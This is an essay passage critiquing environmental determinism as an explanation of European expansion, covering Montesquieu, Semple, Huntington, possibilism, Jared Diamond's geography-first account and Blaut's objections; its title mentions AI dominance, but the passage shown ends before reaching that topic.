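# Critiques of environmental determinism in explaining European expansion, and what they imply for claims that AI dominance is inevitable

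## Environmental determinism and the question of European expansion

Environmental determinism is the view that physical surroundings (climate, landforms, soils, wild plants and animals) determine the main differences between the histories of human societies. Writers have used it to explain things as varied as religion and the temper of mountain villagers, but its largest and most disputed use has been to explain how Europeans came to rule most of the world between the voyages of Columbus and the First World War. An explanation that starts from physical surroundings and works forward to the empires is a geography-first account. Most academic geographers gave up environmental determinism in the first half of the twentieth century, but it came back in the 1990s in bestselling books of world history.

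### What has to be explained

European expansion is usually measured by the share of the globe that Europeans had gained control of by 1914, which the economic historian Philip Hoffman puts at 84 percent in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015). The figure is often shortened to the claim that Europeans "conquered" 84 percent of the globe between 1492 and 1914, which is slightly misleading. The 84 percent is a share of the world's land excluding Antarctica, and it includes Europe itself (about 8 percent), the whole Russian Empire, and former colonies such as the United States, which had governed itself for more than a century by 1914. It excludes the non-European parts of the Ottoman Empire. Removing Europe from the calculation changes the result little, since Europeans controlled or had once controlled about 76 of the remaining 92 percentage points, or some 83 percent of the land outside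 Europe.

Historians had repeated the 84 percent figure from a 1973 book by David Fieldhouse, who gave no source, so Hoffman redid the calculation and got between 83.0 and 84.4 percent. The matching figure for 1800, 35 percent, is less certain. Hoffman's own estimates ranged from 36 to 51 percent, depending on how much of the land that Europeans claimed in the Americas and Russian Asia they really controlled, and he kept the lower, older number. Europeans did not win all this territory by fighting, though he holds that the threat of force always stood behind their claims. Peter Turchin, in a review also titled *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, suggests that the 84 percent figure understates European dominance, because the remaining 16 percent included states such as China, which was not truly independent after the Opium Wars.

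European expansion would have seemed unlikely in the year 900. Western Europe was poor and violent, and its one city, Córdoba, belonged to the Muslim world, while the Middle East and southern China were far richer. An account of the expansion has to explain two gaps. The first is between the peoples of Eurasia and those of the Americas, Australia and the Pacific Islands, who had neither guns nor resistance to Old World diseases. The second is between Europeans and the Chinese, Japanese, Ottomans and South Asians, who had early access to the same weapons and the same resistance to disease. An account may explain the first gap but not the second. Industrialization alone explains neither, because Europeans already held about a third of the world's land by 1800, when industrialization had scarcely begun in Britain and had not reached the rest of Europe.

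### From Montesquieu to Huntington

The idea that surroundings make peoples what they are is much older than the European empires. Aristotle thought that cold made northern Europeans spirited but unskilled, that heat made Asians clever but servile, and that the Greeks, who lived in between, could rule the world if they formed a single state. Montesquieu, in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), instead attributed the advantage to barren ground, which he said makes people industrious, brave and fit for war, while fertile ground makes them soft. In an Econlib essay that presents these passages together, the geographer Pierre Desrochers repeats an old complaint of the critics, that whichever culture is dominant always turns out to have had the best geography. Voltaire made a related objection, that climate could not by itself explain why the Parisians, whom the Roman emperor Julian had admired for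 their gravity, were like playful children in Voltaire's own day, since the climate of Paris had not changed.

Environmental determinism long rested on religious belief. In *Environmentalism and Eurocentrism*, the geographer James Blaut (1999), a fierce critic of the tradition, argues that most European intellectuals in the days of Montesquieu, Johann Gottfried Herder and the nineteenth-century German geographer Carl Ritter took it for granted that a Christian God would give Christian Europeans the better environment. They saw geography as one of the means by which Providence worked, so explaining history by geography was compatible with their faith. When overtly religious explanations went out of fashion, writers replaced them with a combination of race and environment. Blaut objects to the tradition's Eurocentrism, the habit of treating Europe as the natural centre or goal of world history.

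Friedrich Ratzel, a German trained as a naturalist, tried to make the subject a science in the late nineteenth century. Drawing on evolution, he argued that peoples spread, compete for space and adapt to the land they occupy much as species do, and that a state grows like an organism. He also popularized the word *Lebensraum*, "living space", which German expansionists and later the Nazis used to justify conquest in eastern Europe.

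His American pupil Ellen Churchill Semple dropped the comparison of states with organisms in *Influences of Geographic Environment* (1911) and restated the rest of his ideas for English readers. The book begins "Man is a product of the earth's surface" and goes on to make bolder claims, such as that mountains give a man leg muscles of iron, and that the desert, with its leisure and unbroken horizon, gives the herdsman a single God and eventually an appetite for empire. Her method was more careful than these claims suggest. She compared peoples of different races who lived in similar geographic conditions, such as the Scythians whom Herodotus described and the Kirghiz of her own day, who were both mounted herdsmen on dry grassland. Where their economies or histories were alike, she inferred that surroundings, not race, had made them so. She also avoided the phrase "geographic determinant"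 and wrote instead of factors and influences. But her method collects resemblances. Peoples who live differently in similar surroundings, or who succeed one another in the same place with different ways of life, would count against it. Such cases are not hard to find, since wheat now grows on much of the Black Sea steppe where Scythian herds once grazed.

Semple at least begins to answer Voltaire's objection by arguing that an unchanging mountain range can have changing effects. The Alps once barred the weak and the timid. By 1911, with railways running through them, they barred the poor, and goods too bulky and cheap to be worth the freight. The point is fair, and it means the mountains can still be a cause, but they explain the change only together with the railway, a technology they did not produce.

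Writers who replaced race with environment as an explanation still ranked peoples. Semple wrote that heat, damp and tropical disease soon bring newcomers down to "the dead level of economic inefficiency characteristic of the native races". She championed the Panama Canal as a work of Anglo-Saxon mastery and readily joined others in calling American expansion inevitable. Ellsworth Huntington of Yale went further in *Civilization and Climate* (1915). He compared the output of factory workers with the weather, inferred which climates best stimulate human energy, and mapped them. He then compared this map with a second one, based on correspondents' grades of how civilized each region of the world was. The maps agreed well, with north-western Europe and the north-eastern United States near the top of both, but this proves little because most of the graders were Europeans and Americans. The theory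 was still politically useful. If climate had made some peoples energetic and others sluggish, governments could present colonial rule as a fact of nature rather than a policy they had to defend.

### Possibilism, and the return of determinism

French geographers around Paul Vidal de la Blache developed possibilism, the main rival to environmental determinism. It holds that surroundings set limits and offer options, among which people choose. Vidal's central concept was the *genre de vie*, a group's established way of making a living, such as herding or growing vines. The same area can usually support several. Which one a group adopts depends on its habits, skills and history, and the group then alters the land to suit it. The historian Lucien Febvre had direct experience of Vidal's school in his youth, as Melero i Bellmunt recounts in *Lucien Febvre*, and he became its polemicist. In *A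 geographical introduction to history*, the English version of *La terre et l'évolution humaine*, Febvre (1924) gave one section to "Ratzel's mistake" and in another denied that geography claims to be a science of necessities. He held that states are always man-made.

Even if possibilism establishes that people chose among several options, it does not explain why they chose the one they did. Vidal and Febvre in effect left that question to historians, perhaps rightly. Possibilism therefore leaves room for an explanation of European expansion but does not supply one.

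In the United States, Carl Sauer, at Berkeley, reversed the determinists' account of cause and effect. From 1925 he urged geographers to study the cultural landscape, the land as people have remade it by clearing, burning, planting and building. In his account, culture acts on the natural area to produce the landscape. Sauer would first ask whether the inhabitants of a treeless plain had burned the trees, whereas a determinist would ask how the plain had affected its inhabitants.

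Geographers dropped determinism partly because they doubted its scientific quality. Keighren (2007), in a thesis on how readers received Semple's book, found that some saw it as a timely manifesto for scientific geography, while others thought it was conceptually flawed and could damage the credibility of a discipline that universities had only begun to recognize. Determinism's ties to racial ranking and empire had once helped it gain support, but later did much to discredit it, particularly after the Nazi years. By the end of the century, Blaut reports, most geographers regarded it as a musty relic.

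Writers outside the discipline of geography revived environmental determinism. Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), which explains human history since the Ice Age mainly through geography, won a Pulitzer Prize and sold over a million copies. David Landes's *The Wealth and Poverty of Nations* (1998) also gave a large role to Europe's natural advantages. Unlike Huntington, Diamond insists that all peoples are equally creative. Even so, many human geographers have met the newer work with scepticism and some surprise, according to Radcliffe, Watson and colleagues (2010) in *Environmentalist thinking and/in geography*. They grant that it differs from early twentieth-century determinism but find that it still relies on biological accounts of human culture.

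### Causes, choices and rules

A proximate cause is close to the event, and an ultimate cause is a remote one that, if the explanation is right, accounts for the proximate ones. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 167 men, overcame an Inca bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000 and captured the emperor Atahualpa. According to Hoffman, the proximate causes include surprise, discipline, and swords and lances wielded by horsemen. Diamond looks for the ultimate cause in the distribution of wild animals, because Eurasia had horses and many other large species that people could tame and the Americas had very few. A historian can accept both explanations, and the dispute is over whether the ultimate cause leads to the proximate ones more or less by itself or only with a great deal of help from other causes.

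An outcome is contingent if it depends on particular events or choices that could easily have gone otherwise. In History News Network's interview *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, Hoffman suggests that if Charlemagne's empire had stayed intact for another generation, a dominant power might have arisen in Europe, and people might now be asking why China had conquered the world. A robust outcome, by contrast, would have come about by many different routes. The deaths of Native Americans from Old World diseases look robust. Hoffman argues that Chinese or Middle Eastern invaders would have had the same resistance to these diseases, and that Native Americans would still have died.

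Agency is the capacity of people and groups to make choices that change what happens. The Khoi of southern Africa kept herds and did not farm. Most of their land was too dry for rain-fed crops, but Blaut points out that they could have farmed a few riverside areas and must have known how their Xhosa neighbours farmed. In his account, they chose to remain herders.

Institutions are the lasting rules of political and economic life, such as property law, taxation and limits on rulers. European kings could levy taxes for war without bearing the costs themselves, and they rarely lost the throne after a defeat. Hoffman remarks in the History News Network interview that even Versailles took less than 2 percent of Louis XIV's tax revenue, and that war took the rest.

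### Four claims under one word

Much of the quarrel comes from the word "determinism" itself, which runs together at least four claims of very different strength.

1. Environment matters: it makes some developments easier or likelier than others.
2. Environment sets limits: it rules some developments out.
3. Environment fixes the broad outcome: whatever people had decided along the way, history would have reached much the same large-scale result.
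4. Environment fixes the details: it settles particular events, beliefs and institutions as well.

These claims differ in what they imply about the histories that could have followed from the world's geography at the end of the last Ice Age. If environment merely matters, some of these histories are more probable than others. If it sets limits, some are impossible. If it fixes the broad outcome, all the possible histories end in roughly the same way, and if it fixes the details, only one history is possible.

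Hardly anyone disputes the two weaker claims. Desrochers, a critic of determinism, observes in his Econlib essay that one does not fault the Swiss for contributing little to maritime technology or the Inuit for failing to develop agriculture. Possibilism holds that environment sets limits and that people determine what happens within them. Semple's claims range from the weakest to the strongest, sometimes within a few pages. She writes that natural conditions determine the direction of human migration "within certain limits", which is a modest claim. But she also traces the passion of the Massachusetts abolitionists to the granite soil of New England, using environment to explain even the details.

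Each claim contains the weaker ones listed before it, so an objection that defeats a strong claim may leave the weaker ones standing, and evidence for a weak claim does not establish the stronger ones. Showing that Cortés could easily have failed in Mexico refutes the claim that environment fixes the details, but it doesn't settle whether a later expedition from Eurasia would have succeeded. Evidence that horses helped Pizarro shows that environment matters, which falls far short of showing that it fixed the fate of the Americas. The same care applies to any structural argument, meaning an argument that standing conditions, rather than particular decisions, settle an outcome. Those conditions could be rivers and crops or the incentives behind a new technology.

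The claim about the broad outcome also depends heavily on how broadly one describes that outcome. A broad description is that some Eurasian society would come to dominate the other continents. A much more specific one is that western Europeans would do so, and a still more specific one is that they would control 84 percent of the land by 1914. Geography might have determined the first outcome and left the others to politics or luck.

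Even careful definitions of environmental determinism do not settle which claim an author is making. *Environmental Determinism* (Meyer and Guss, 2017) defines it both as treating the environment as a factor that acts on human affairs independently and from outside, and as placing an overriding emphasis on the environment. It distinguishes both from fatalism, the belief that an environmental factor always and necessarily produces a certain outcome. An author can therefore be a determinist by these definitions without believing that any outcome was inevitable. When a critic calls a book determinist and its author denies it, both may be right if the critic means the book's emphasis on the environment and the author means fatalism.

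## The geography-first account of Jared Diamond

Jared Diamond, a physiologist who also studied the evolution of birds, wrote *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) to answer a question he heard in New Guinea in 1972. Yali, a local politician, asked him why white people had developed so much "cargo", meaning manufactured goods, while black people had so little of their own. Diamond widened the question to all the continents and the last 13,000 years. At the start of that period everyone lived by hunting and gathering. By 1500 much of Eurasia had iron tools and states, the Incas and Aztecs ruled empires with stone tools and a little bronze, and all Aboriginal Australians were still hunter-gatherers. Diamond asks why Europeans went on to conquer the Americas and Australia, rather than the reverse.

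Diamond's main aim was to replace racial explanations. *Why Did Human History Unfold Differently On Different Continents For The Last 13,000 Years?* (Diamond, 1997), a talk, argues that many people accept such explanations by default because nobody has given them a convincing alternative. He finds no evidence for the differences in average IQ that these explanations assume. *The Evolution of Guns and Germs*, a chapter in which Diamond restates the theory, goes further and suggests that New Guineans are probably more intelligent on average than Europeans, partly because natural selection for intelligence has been harsher in New Guinea. He calls this an anecdotal impression from thirty years of work there. The theory doesn't need this claim, since it works just as well if all peoples are equally able, and a claim of inherited superiority fits poorly with an attempt to take biology out of the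 comparison.

McNeill (2001), an environmental historian, notes that Diamond seems to define a society's success by its survival and its spread over territory, much as a Darwinian would for a species. Diamond says he is examining power without taking a position on whether it made people happier or healthier. His question also leaves out inequality within societies. Tomlinson (1998), a historian of European expansion, remarks that Yali did not ask why the top tenth of white people have so much cargo and the bottom tenth so little. These points limit the book as a general history, but they matter less for explaining European expansion, which is itself a matter of territory.

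### From wild species to conquest

Diamond starts with the proximate causes of the conquest of the Americas: weapons, horses, Old World diseases, ocean-going ships, governments that could finance voyages, and writing, which gave later explorers maps and sailing directions. He then traces these advantages back to their ultimate causes. The argument is easier to check in the opposite direction, starting with wild plants and animals.

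People can live by farming only if some of the plants around them yield enough food to be worth sowing. Diamond uses the geographer Mark Blumler's list of the 56 wild grasses with the heaviest seeds, which include the ancestors of wheat and barley. His candidates for animal domestication are the wild land mammals that eat plants or a mixed diet and weigh more than 100 pounds (45 kilograms) on average. He counts these species and compares them with the ones people actually domesticated.

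| Region | Large-seeded grasses | Large mammals: candidates | Large mammals: domesticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurasia and North Africa | 39 | 72 | 13 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 4 | 51 | 0 |
| The Americas | 11 | 24 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Eurasia's large-seeded grasses are concentrated in the west. Of the 39 species in the top row, 33 grow in western Asia, Europe and North Africa and only 6 in East Asia, fewer than in the Americas. Yet Chinese farmers began early and came to feed one of the largest populations on earth, so a shortage of these grasses cannot have been much of a barrier there. The count is better evidence for the head start of the Fertile Crescent, the arc of land in the Middle East where farming first began, than for an advantage shared by all Eurasians.

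Diamond also rates maize, the main American cereal, as poor in protein. The anthropologist Dennis Tedlock objects in Times Higher Education's *Why China didn't colonise Europe* (1997) that Native Americans prepared maize dough with lime or ash, which greatly raises the amount of protein the body can use. He adds that protein-rich amaranth was almost as important to the Aztecs as maize. If he is right, American farmers were less handicapped than a comparison of raw grains suggests.

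Another problem is that a smaller supply of candidate mammals accounts for most of the gap in domesticated species between Eurasia and the Americas, but for much less of the gap between Eurasia and Africa. Eurasians domesticated 13 of their 72 large candidate species. At that rate, Africans would have domesticated about nine of their 51 candidates, but they domesticated none. The 24 American candidates would have yielded about four domesticated species, and they yielded one (the llama, with its close relative the alpaca). The African case therefore depends mainly on Diamond's further claim that none of the 51 species was suitable.

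To be suitable for domestication, a species has to meet several conditions, and failing one is usually enough to rule it out. People must be able to supply its food. It must grow quickly, breed in captivity, have a manageable temper and not panic when fenced in. It should also live in groups whose members submit to a dominant animal, because people can then take that animal's place.

Diamond offers independent evidence that some species were unsuitable for domestication. Without it, he would be arguing in a circle, inferring that a species was unsuitable from the fact that nobody had domesticated it. African herders took up Eurasian cattle and sheep, and Native Americans took up horses, soon after the animals reached them, so neither lacked interest in keeping livestock. People had domesticated all the important large mammals by about 2500 BC, and modern attempts to add others, such as the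 eland and the zebra, have had little success. The modern attempts are weaker evidence than the quick adoption of imported animals, since a breeder who already has cattle and horses has little reason to spend centuries on zebras.

The Americas had few candidates for domestication because more than 80 percent of their large mammal species, including horses and camels, went extinct about 13,000 years ago. Diamond thinks the first people to arrive there probably exterminated them. If so, people helped create the shortage that he treats as an environmental cause, through the kind of human change to the land that Sauer studied.

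Once people had domesticated a species, its value depended on how far it could spread. Diamond's continental-axis hypothesis is that crops and inventions spread faster across Eurasia because the continent runs mainly east to west. A crop moving east or west stays at roughly the same latitude, so it keeps the day length, and often the climate, that it has adapted to. Wheat, barley, sheep and goats spread in both directions from the Fertile Crescent, and chickens reached Europe from Southeast Asia.

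The Americas and Africa run mainly north to south. The turkey never reached the Andes from Mexico, llamas never reached Mexico from the Andes, and maize took thousands of years to adapt to North America's shorter growing season. Diamond sees this delay as the main reason the Mississippi Valley had no populous, politically advanced society until about AD 1000. In Africa, wheat and barley, which need winter rain, could not spread south of Ethiopia. Sorghum and millet, domesticated in regions of summer rain, later spread only as far as Natal, short of the winter-rain country around the Cape. The hypothesis can be tested because it implies that differences in latitude and climate should have slowed the spread of crops everywhere.

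Farming and herding typically supported ten to a hundred times as many people on the same land as hunting and gathering. Farmers could also store a surplus to feed rulers, scribes, metalworkers and soldiers who grew no food themselves. Diamond's example is the British war against the Maori of New Zealand. The Maori won some stunning victories, but their fighters soon had to go home to tend their gardens, and Britain's full-time soldiers eventually wore them down. Large, dense populations also kept crowd diseases in circulation. Diamond traces most of these to diseases of domestic animals. For smallpox, he names cows as the source in the chapter and camels as a possible source in the talk.

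Diamond considers the chain most direct for horses and germs, and less direct for guns, ships, political organization and writing. So he concludes in the talk only that the European advantages seem to him "ultimately traceable in large part" to domesticated species and the east-west axis. The Incas are an awkward case for the less direct links because, as Tedlock's Times Higher Education review points out, they had neither guns nor writing but built a state far larger than any in the Andes today.

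### Islands as experiments

Diamond thinks Polynesia comes close to a laboratory experiment in which the same people settle different continents. He compares islands that related groups of Polynesian farmers settled over a few thousand years. The islands differed in climate, geology, size, terrain, isolation and the food available from the sea. By the time Europeans arrived, population density ranged from about 5 people per square mile on the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, to about 1,100 on tiny Anuta. Hawaii had powerful hereditary chiefs and specialized craftsmen, while the Moriori of the Chathams had a simple hunter-gatherer society.

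The Moriori and the Maori descended from the same people. The tropical crops that the Moriori's ancestors brought could not grow in the cold Chatham Islands, so they went back to hunting and gathering. The Moriori numbered about 2,000 and had renounced war. The Maori of northern New Zealand had farms, dense populations and a long history of fighting one another. In 1835 about 900 Maori landed on the Chathams with guns, clubs and axes. They killed hundreds of Moriori and enslaved the rest.

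The comparison is a strong argument against racial explanations, because two groups with the same ancestry became very different within a few centuries. It is also good evidence that environment affects population density, since the failure of crops on the Chathams had little to do with human choice. It is weaker evidence about war and conquest. The Maori had acquired their guns from Europeans and arrived on a European ship, so Polynesian conditions do not fully explain what happened in 1835. Living on a small, remote island also does not always lead people to renounce war. Diamond's own later book, *Collapse* (2005), describes fighting between clans on Easter Island, which is smaller and more remote than the Chathams, although its people did farm.

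Tasmania supports a different part of the theory, that isolation and a small population slow the growth of technology. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 10,000 years ago, and Diamond puts its population at 4,000 when Europeans first visited in 1642. The Tasmanians lacked many of the tools that mainland Australians had. They had even lost bone tools and fishing, which were present when the land bridge disappeared but had vanished by about 1500 BC.

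Diamond argues that every society sometimes gives up a useful practice. Where many societies are in contact, some will keep the practice, and they either displace the society that dropped it or show it how to resume the practice. The Tasmanians had no neighbours who could do either. This is plausible, but it rests largely on evidence from one island, and giving up fish is not obviously a loss if people can get better food for less effort.

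The same reasoning shows why Diamond gives so little weight to choice on a continental scale. If one group in a crowded region refuses to farm or use metal, neighbours that do will eventually outnumber it, conquer it or persuade it to follow. Individual choices can therefore vary widely with little effect on the general direction of change. The argument works only where many societies compete. It also identifies which practices are likely to spread, but not which society will benefit most from them.

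### How much Diamond claims

On the four-step scale, Diamond makes a claim about a robust outcome, that environment fixes the broad result, at least for whole continents. He says in the chapter that differences among peoples themselves have nothing to do with history's broadest pattern, and that where a genius such as Alexander the Great happened to be born cannot explain it. In the book's epilogue, he imagines exchanging the populations of Aboriginal Australia and Eurasia during the last Ice Age. He expects that the original Australians' descendants would now occupy Eurasia, the Americas and most of Australia, and the original Eurasians' descendants would be the oppressed minority in Australia.

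Diamond allows that individuals and "cultural idiosyncrasies", local customs with no environmental cause, can make history unpredictable. Tomlinson notes that one of Diamond's examples is a fifteenth-century struggle at the Chinese court that ended China's great voyages. Diamond treats this as an accident, like the failure of the July 1944 plot to kill Hitler. In *When east meets west* (1997), a Marxist review, Harman praises Diamond's account of early farming but finds him weak on why north-western Europe in particular did the conquering. Diamond's case is much stronger for the gap between Eurasia and the other continents than for the gap between Europeans and other Eurasians.

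Some of Diamond's wording is stronger than his argument. The American edition is subtitled *The Fates of Human Societies*, and "fates" suggests that the outcomes were settled in advance. Blaut opens his review with Diamond's sentence "Environment molds history", and takes the theory to be that culture affects only minor details. Diamond also calls technology "the leading cause of history's broadest pattern", because it is the direct means by which some peoples conquered others. Tedlock objects that this turns a means into a cause and leaves out the people who decided to use it. Diamond's claim is odd even by his own standards, since technology is one of the proximate causes he sets out to explain.

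The television version was even blunter. According to Desrochers in Econlib, the book appeared in 36 languages and became a National Geographic series, whose narrator summarized Diamond's theory as the claim that the land itself separates winners from losers. Desrochers also notes that Diamond put his discussion of earlier writing on geographical determinism in the endnotes, where readers of a bestseller were unlikely to learn how old the idea was.

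### His replies to the charge of determinism

Diamond anticipated the charge of "geographic determinism" in the book. He wrote that the label suggests that human creativity counts for nothing and that people are passive robots, and he rejected both ideas. In his view every society has inventive people, but some environments give them more materials and better conditions for using their inventions. This answers the accusation that he thinks people are passive, but not the objection that he thinks the broad result was settled, because the environment could still determine that result however inventive people are.

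In a 2005 interview that Laichas published as *A Conversation with Jared Diamond*, a high-school student asked Diamond about Blaut's criticism. Diamond replied that the environment does not determine what will happen but "places limits on what's possible", and that some of these limits are severe and others fuzzy. As an example of a severe limit, he said the Inuit could not have farmed in the Arctic even if they had wanted to. *Jared Diamond lunch interview* (Kottke, 2009) records that he made the same point to the Financial Times in 2009 and added that people could call this geographical determinism if they wished.

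The Inuit case supports only the claim that environment sets limits, but Diamond's thought experiment about exchanging populations requires a much stronger claim. His remarks on Australia in the 2005 interview are closer to the dispute. He said that the available plants and animals kept Australians from becoming farmers, but that some seemed to be moving in that direction and had begun to process small seeds. If farming was possible there but slow to develop, the limit was a fuzzy one, which leaves more room for choice and chance.

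Diamond also told the students that historians who accuse him of neglecting culture have misunderstood him, because the whole book is about culture, by which he meant the different ways cultures responded to their environments. Critics can accept that description and still object that he treats culture mainly as a response and seldom as a cause. He called Blaut's views "absolutely extreme" and said he had found a few dozen factual errors on a page, but gave no examples.

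Diamond's most useful reply concerns scale. Another student asked why choice is so prominent in *Collapse*, whose subtitle is *How Societies Choose to Fail or Succeed*, when it has so small a part in *Guns, Germs, and Steel*. Diamond said he had not changed his mind and that the two books are about different problems. *Collapse* is about why some single societies solve problems such as deforestation and others do not, while the earlier book is about whole continents over thousands of years. The two positions are consistent if the choices of many societies tend to cancel out over a large area and a long time. They may not cancel out if one society's choice affects everyone else, as a decision by the ruler of a continental empire might.

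### Other geography-first accounts

Blaut criticizes both Diamond and David Landes as environmental determinists, but they explain different things. Landes, an economic historian, mainly asks why Europe grew rich. He thinks its mild climate and reliable rain helped, but he gives more weight to culture, including attitudes to work, thrift and invention. Diamond tries to avoid explanations based on such differences between peoples. Eric Jones, in *The European Miracle* (1981), also concentrates on Europe and its Asian rivals. He argues that Europe suffered less from natural disasters and that its scattered areas of good farmland helped keep it divided among competing states, but his explanation also includes the conduct of rulers.

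Ian Morris, an archaeologist and historian, is closer to Diamond. In *Why the West Rules—For Now* (2010), he treats large groups of people as much the same everywhere and uses geography to explain the differences between East and West. He emphasizes more than Diamond does how technology changes the effects of geography, as Semple did when she wrote about railways through the Alps. For most of history, western Europe's position on the Atlantic put it at the edge of the civilized world. Once sailors could cross the ocean, the same position put Europeans much closer to the Americas than the Chinese were.

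## Geographers' and anthropologists' charges of determinism and Eurocentrism

Geographers and anthropologists argue that Diamond gets facts about crops and climates wrong, that he gives the environment too much weight and culture too little, and that his account excuses the people who built the empires. Archaeological and botanical evidence can settle much of the first dispute. The second is about emphasis, and the third is an ethical charge that critics could make even if Diamond had every fact right.

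Blaut's 1999 essay is the most detailed factual attack. He allows the claim that some feature of Europe's environment helped Europeans, but he objects to arguments that credit Europe with an advantage it did not have, that treat the environment as an important cause when the important causes were cultural, or that compare Europe with a false picture of other places. He considers false comparison the most serious fault, and most of his evidence against Diamond concerns it. His criticism extends to possibilism, which he thinks is usually indistinguishable from determinism.

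### Tropical crops

Blaut thinks Diamond's argument about continental axes conceals a more traditional claim, that temperate lands are better for human progress than tropical ones. Farming began more or less independently in several centres, only two of which, the Fertile Crescent and China, are in Eurasia's temperate belt. Blaut lists New Guinea, Ethiopia, West Africa, Mesoamerica and the Andes among the tropical centres. Diamond therefore has to show that the temperate centres were earlier or more important, and Blaut argues that Diamond does so by underrating tropical food.

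Diamond regards root crops such as yams and taro as poor in nutrients. Blaut replies that people made up for any deficiency by eating more of them, along with other foods. Diamond also rates maize below wheat and barley, and Blaut suspects him of confusing moisture content with nutritional value. Blaut adds that people in various places live on small-seeded grains, which a count of large-seeded grasses leaves out. He exaggerates when he says that Diamond ignores sorghum, since Diamond discusses its spread within Africa.

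Eating more is only a partial answer, because a larger harvest takes more land and work, and many root crops keep less well than grain. This matters for Diamond's argument, which depends on farmers storing a surplus for people who grow no food. But the Incas fed an empire partly on potatoes, which they freeze-dried and stored, so depending on a root crop did not prevent them from building a large state.

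Diamond dates the beginning of farming to about 8500 BC in the Fertile Crescent, 7500 BC in China and 7000 BC in New Guinea. Blaut warns that these gaps may partly reflect where archaeologists have looked. They have done far more work in the Near East than in New Guinea or China, and plant remains survive much better in dry ground than in the humid tropics.

Later excavations in New Guinea partly support Blaut. At Kuk Swamp in the highlands, Tim Denham and colleagues reported in 2003 that people were planting on raised mounds by about 6,950 to 6,440 years ago. They also found traces of possible cultivation from about 10,000 years ago, which other archaeologists have questioned. Kuk is good evidence that a tropical people developed farming independently, without cereals. But Diamond had already accepted that, and the secure date is about 2,000 years later than the one he allowed. Blaut's warning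 about poor preservation remains reasonable, but the finds do not show that New Guineans farmed as early as people in the Fertile Crescent.

The evidence supports Diamond better on rice. Blaut complains that Diamond simply declares it a crop of temperate China, when people may have domesticated it in India or Southeast Asia. Archaeologists have since found strong evidence that people domesticated rice in the Yangzi valley, north of the tropics. At Tianluoshan, near the river's mouth, Dorian Fuller and colleagues (2009) studied rice remains from between 6,900 and 6,600 years ago. Domesticated rice keeps its ripe grain until harvest instead of shedding it as wild rice does. The domesticated type rose from 27 to 39 percent of the remains over those three centuries, so domestication was still in progress. People in India also used rice early, but their part in the history of Indian varieties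 is less clear.

### Deserts, mountains and crops that travelled

Blaut points out that deserts and high mountains separate the farming regions of Eurasia's temperate belt, although the belt looks continuous on a map of latitudes. He considers these barriers at least as serious as those between temperate Eurasia and the tropical lands to the south. Goods and techniques also moved by sea, and he thinks they travelled from the Near East across the Indian Ocean, and from China through the South China Sea, as easily as they travelled west to Europe.

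Blaut then lists crops that crossed the supposed north-south barriers. Farmers grew some kinds of wheat as far south as Ethiopia, and rice in both tropical and temperate climates. Sorghum spread from Africa to temperate parts of Asia. Native Americans grew maize from Peru to Canada. Blaut argues that this is unsurprising because domestication largely means adapting plants to the places where people want to grow them. Day length limits some crops, notably wheat, but farmers could usually breed varieties that tolerated a different day length. In his view, Diamond has confused where a plant can grow wild with where people can cultivate it.

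Blaut is equally sceptical about barriers within the Americas. Diamond argues that the narrow Isthmus of Panama and the deserts of northern Mexico slowed the spread of crops and inventions. Blaut replies that people could travel past the isthmus by sea, and that no desert separates north-eastern Mexico from the eastern half of North America.

These examples show that farmers could overcome a change of latitude, but Diamond's hypothesis is about speed. Maize did reach Canada, but Diamond argues that it took thousands of years to adapt on the way. A list of successful crossings cannot show whether crops generally spread faster east-west than north-south, so later researchers turned to statistical tests. The objection about deserts and mountains is harder for Diamond to answer. Either such barriers slowed wheat on its way to China, in which case Eurasia's advantage was smaller than its shape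 suggests, or they hardly slowed it, and he needs to explain why barriers elsewhere mattered so much.

Blaut concedes that Diamond has a stronger case with animals, since people domesticated many of the important large species in the region from North Africa to Central Asia. But Diamond treats draft animals as a cause of agricultural surpluses, whereas Blaut thinks farmers began using animals to pull ploughs and carts once they already had a surplus. Blaut also denies that disease kept horses and cattle out of tropical West Africa. The tsetse fly, which carries a deadly livestock disease, infested only the wetter forest belt, and many herders kept resistant breeds. He thinks the fly's range grew sharply in recent centuries because the slave trade emptied large areas, which returned to bush. If so, some of Africa's apparent natural disadvantage is a result of the slave trade.

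Blaut prefers a simpler explanation for the later development of the Americas. People arrived there late, and it took them a long time to become numerous enough to need farming, so farming and states came late. But this explanation relies no more on culture or choice than Diamond's does. It is also incomplete, because people reached Australia long before they reached the Americas, and Australians were still living mainly by hunting and gathering when Europeans arrived.

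### Peoples who chose not to farm

Diamond attributes the lack of farming at the Cape of Good Hope to its winter rain. Blaut replies that the Khoi chose to remain herders, a decision he calls ecologically and culturally sound. He argues that only a small strip of the winter-rain region, along the southern coast, gets enough rain for crops, and that this strip is too small to support so large an argument. In a shorter web version of the essay, Blaut is a little more cautious and says only that the Khoi "probably" had reasons other than the ones Diamond gives.

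Since Blaut accepts that most Khoi land was too dry for crops, though, choice can have mattered only along the rivers.

Australia is a better case for Blaut. Tropical crops could grow on Cape York, the continent's north-eastern tip. Farmers lived in New Guinea, across the narrow Torres Strait, whose islands serve as stepping stones. Sailors from Makassar in Indonesia traded with Australians near modern Darwin, and Blaut sees no reason why they could not have sailed on to Cape York. He concludes that Australians probably declined to farm because they lived quite well without it. Nobody recorded such a decision, so he infers it from the opportunity to farm, which does seem to have existed.

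Even a free choice can have an environmental cause. If wild food was plentiful in northern Australia, and most people in that position would have kept gathering it, then the food supply explains the choice. Better evidence for culture would be cases where peoples in similar surroundings lived differently, which also count against Semple's method. Franz Boas, who founded modern American anthropology, thought such cases were common. *Anthropology's Guns, Germs, and Steel Problem*, a 2005 post signed "Ozma" on the anthropology blog Savage Minds, quotes his argument that fundamentally different cultures have succeeded one another in the same environment.

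Ozma offers a possible example from lowland South America, where, she says, many peoples treat animals in important respects as social equals. People who think this way may not want to herd animals, so a lack of livestock doesn't prove that there were no suitable species. One reader found this implausible and asked for an example of an animal that people could have domesticated but didn't. Ozma did not name one. Other South Americans domesticated llamas and guinea pigs, so the attitude could explain a lack of livestock in at most part of the continent.

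She also recommends a 2003 article by John Terrell and colleagues, who reject a sharp line between farming and foraging. If people have always managed wild plants and animals in many ways that fall between the two, it is misleading to ask why Australians "failed" to take a single decisive step. Diamond's own remark that some Australians had begun to process small seeds is consistent with this view. Large differences in population would still need explaining, whatever we call the ways people got their food.

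### Is the theory Eurocentric?
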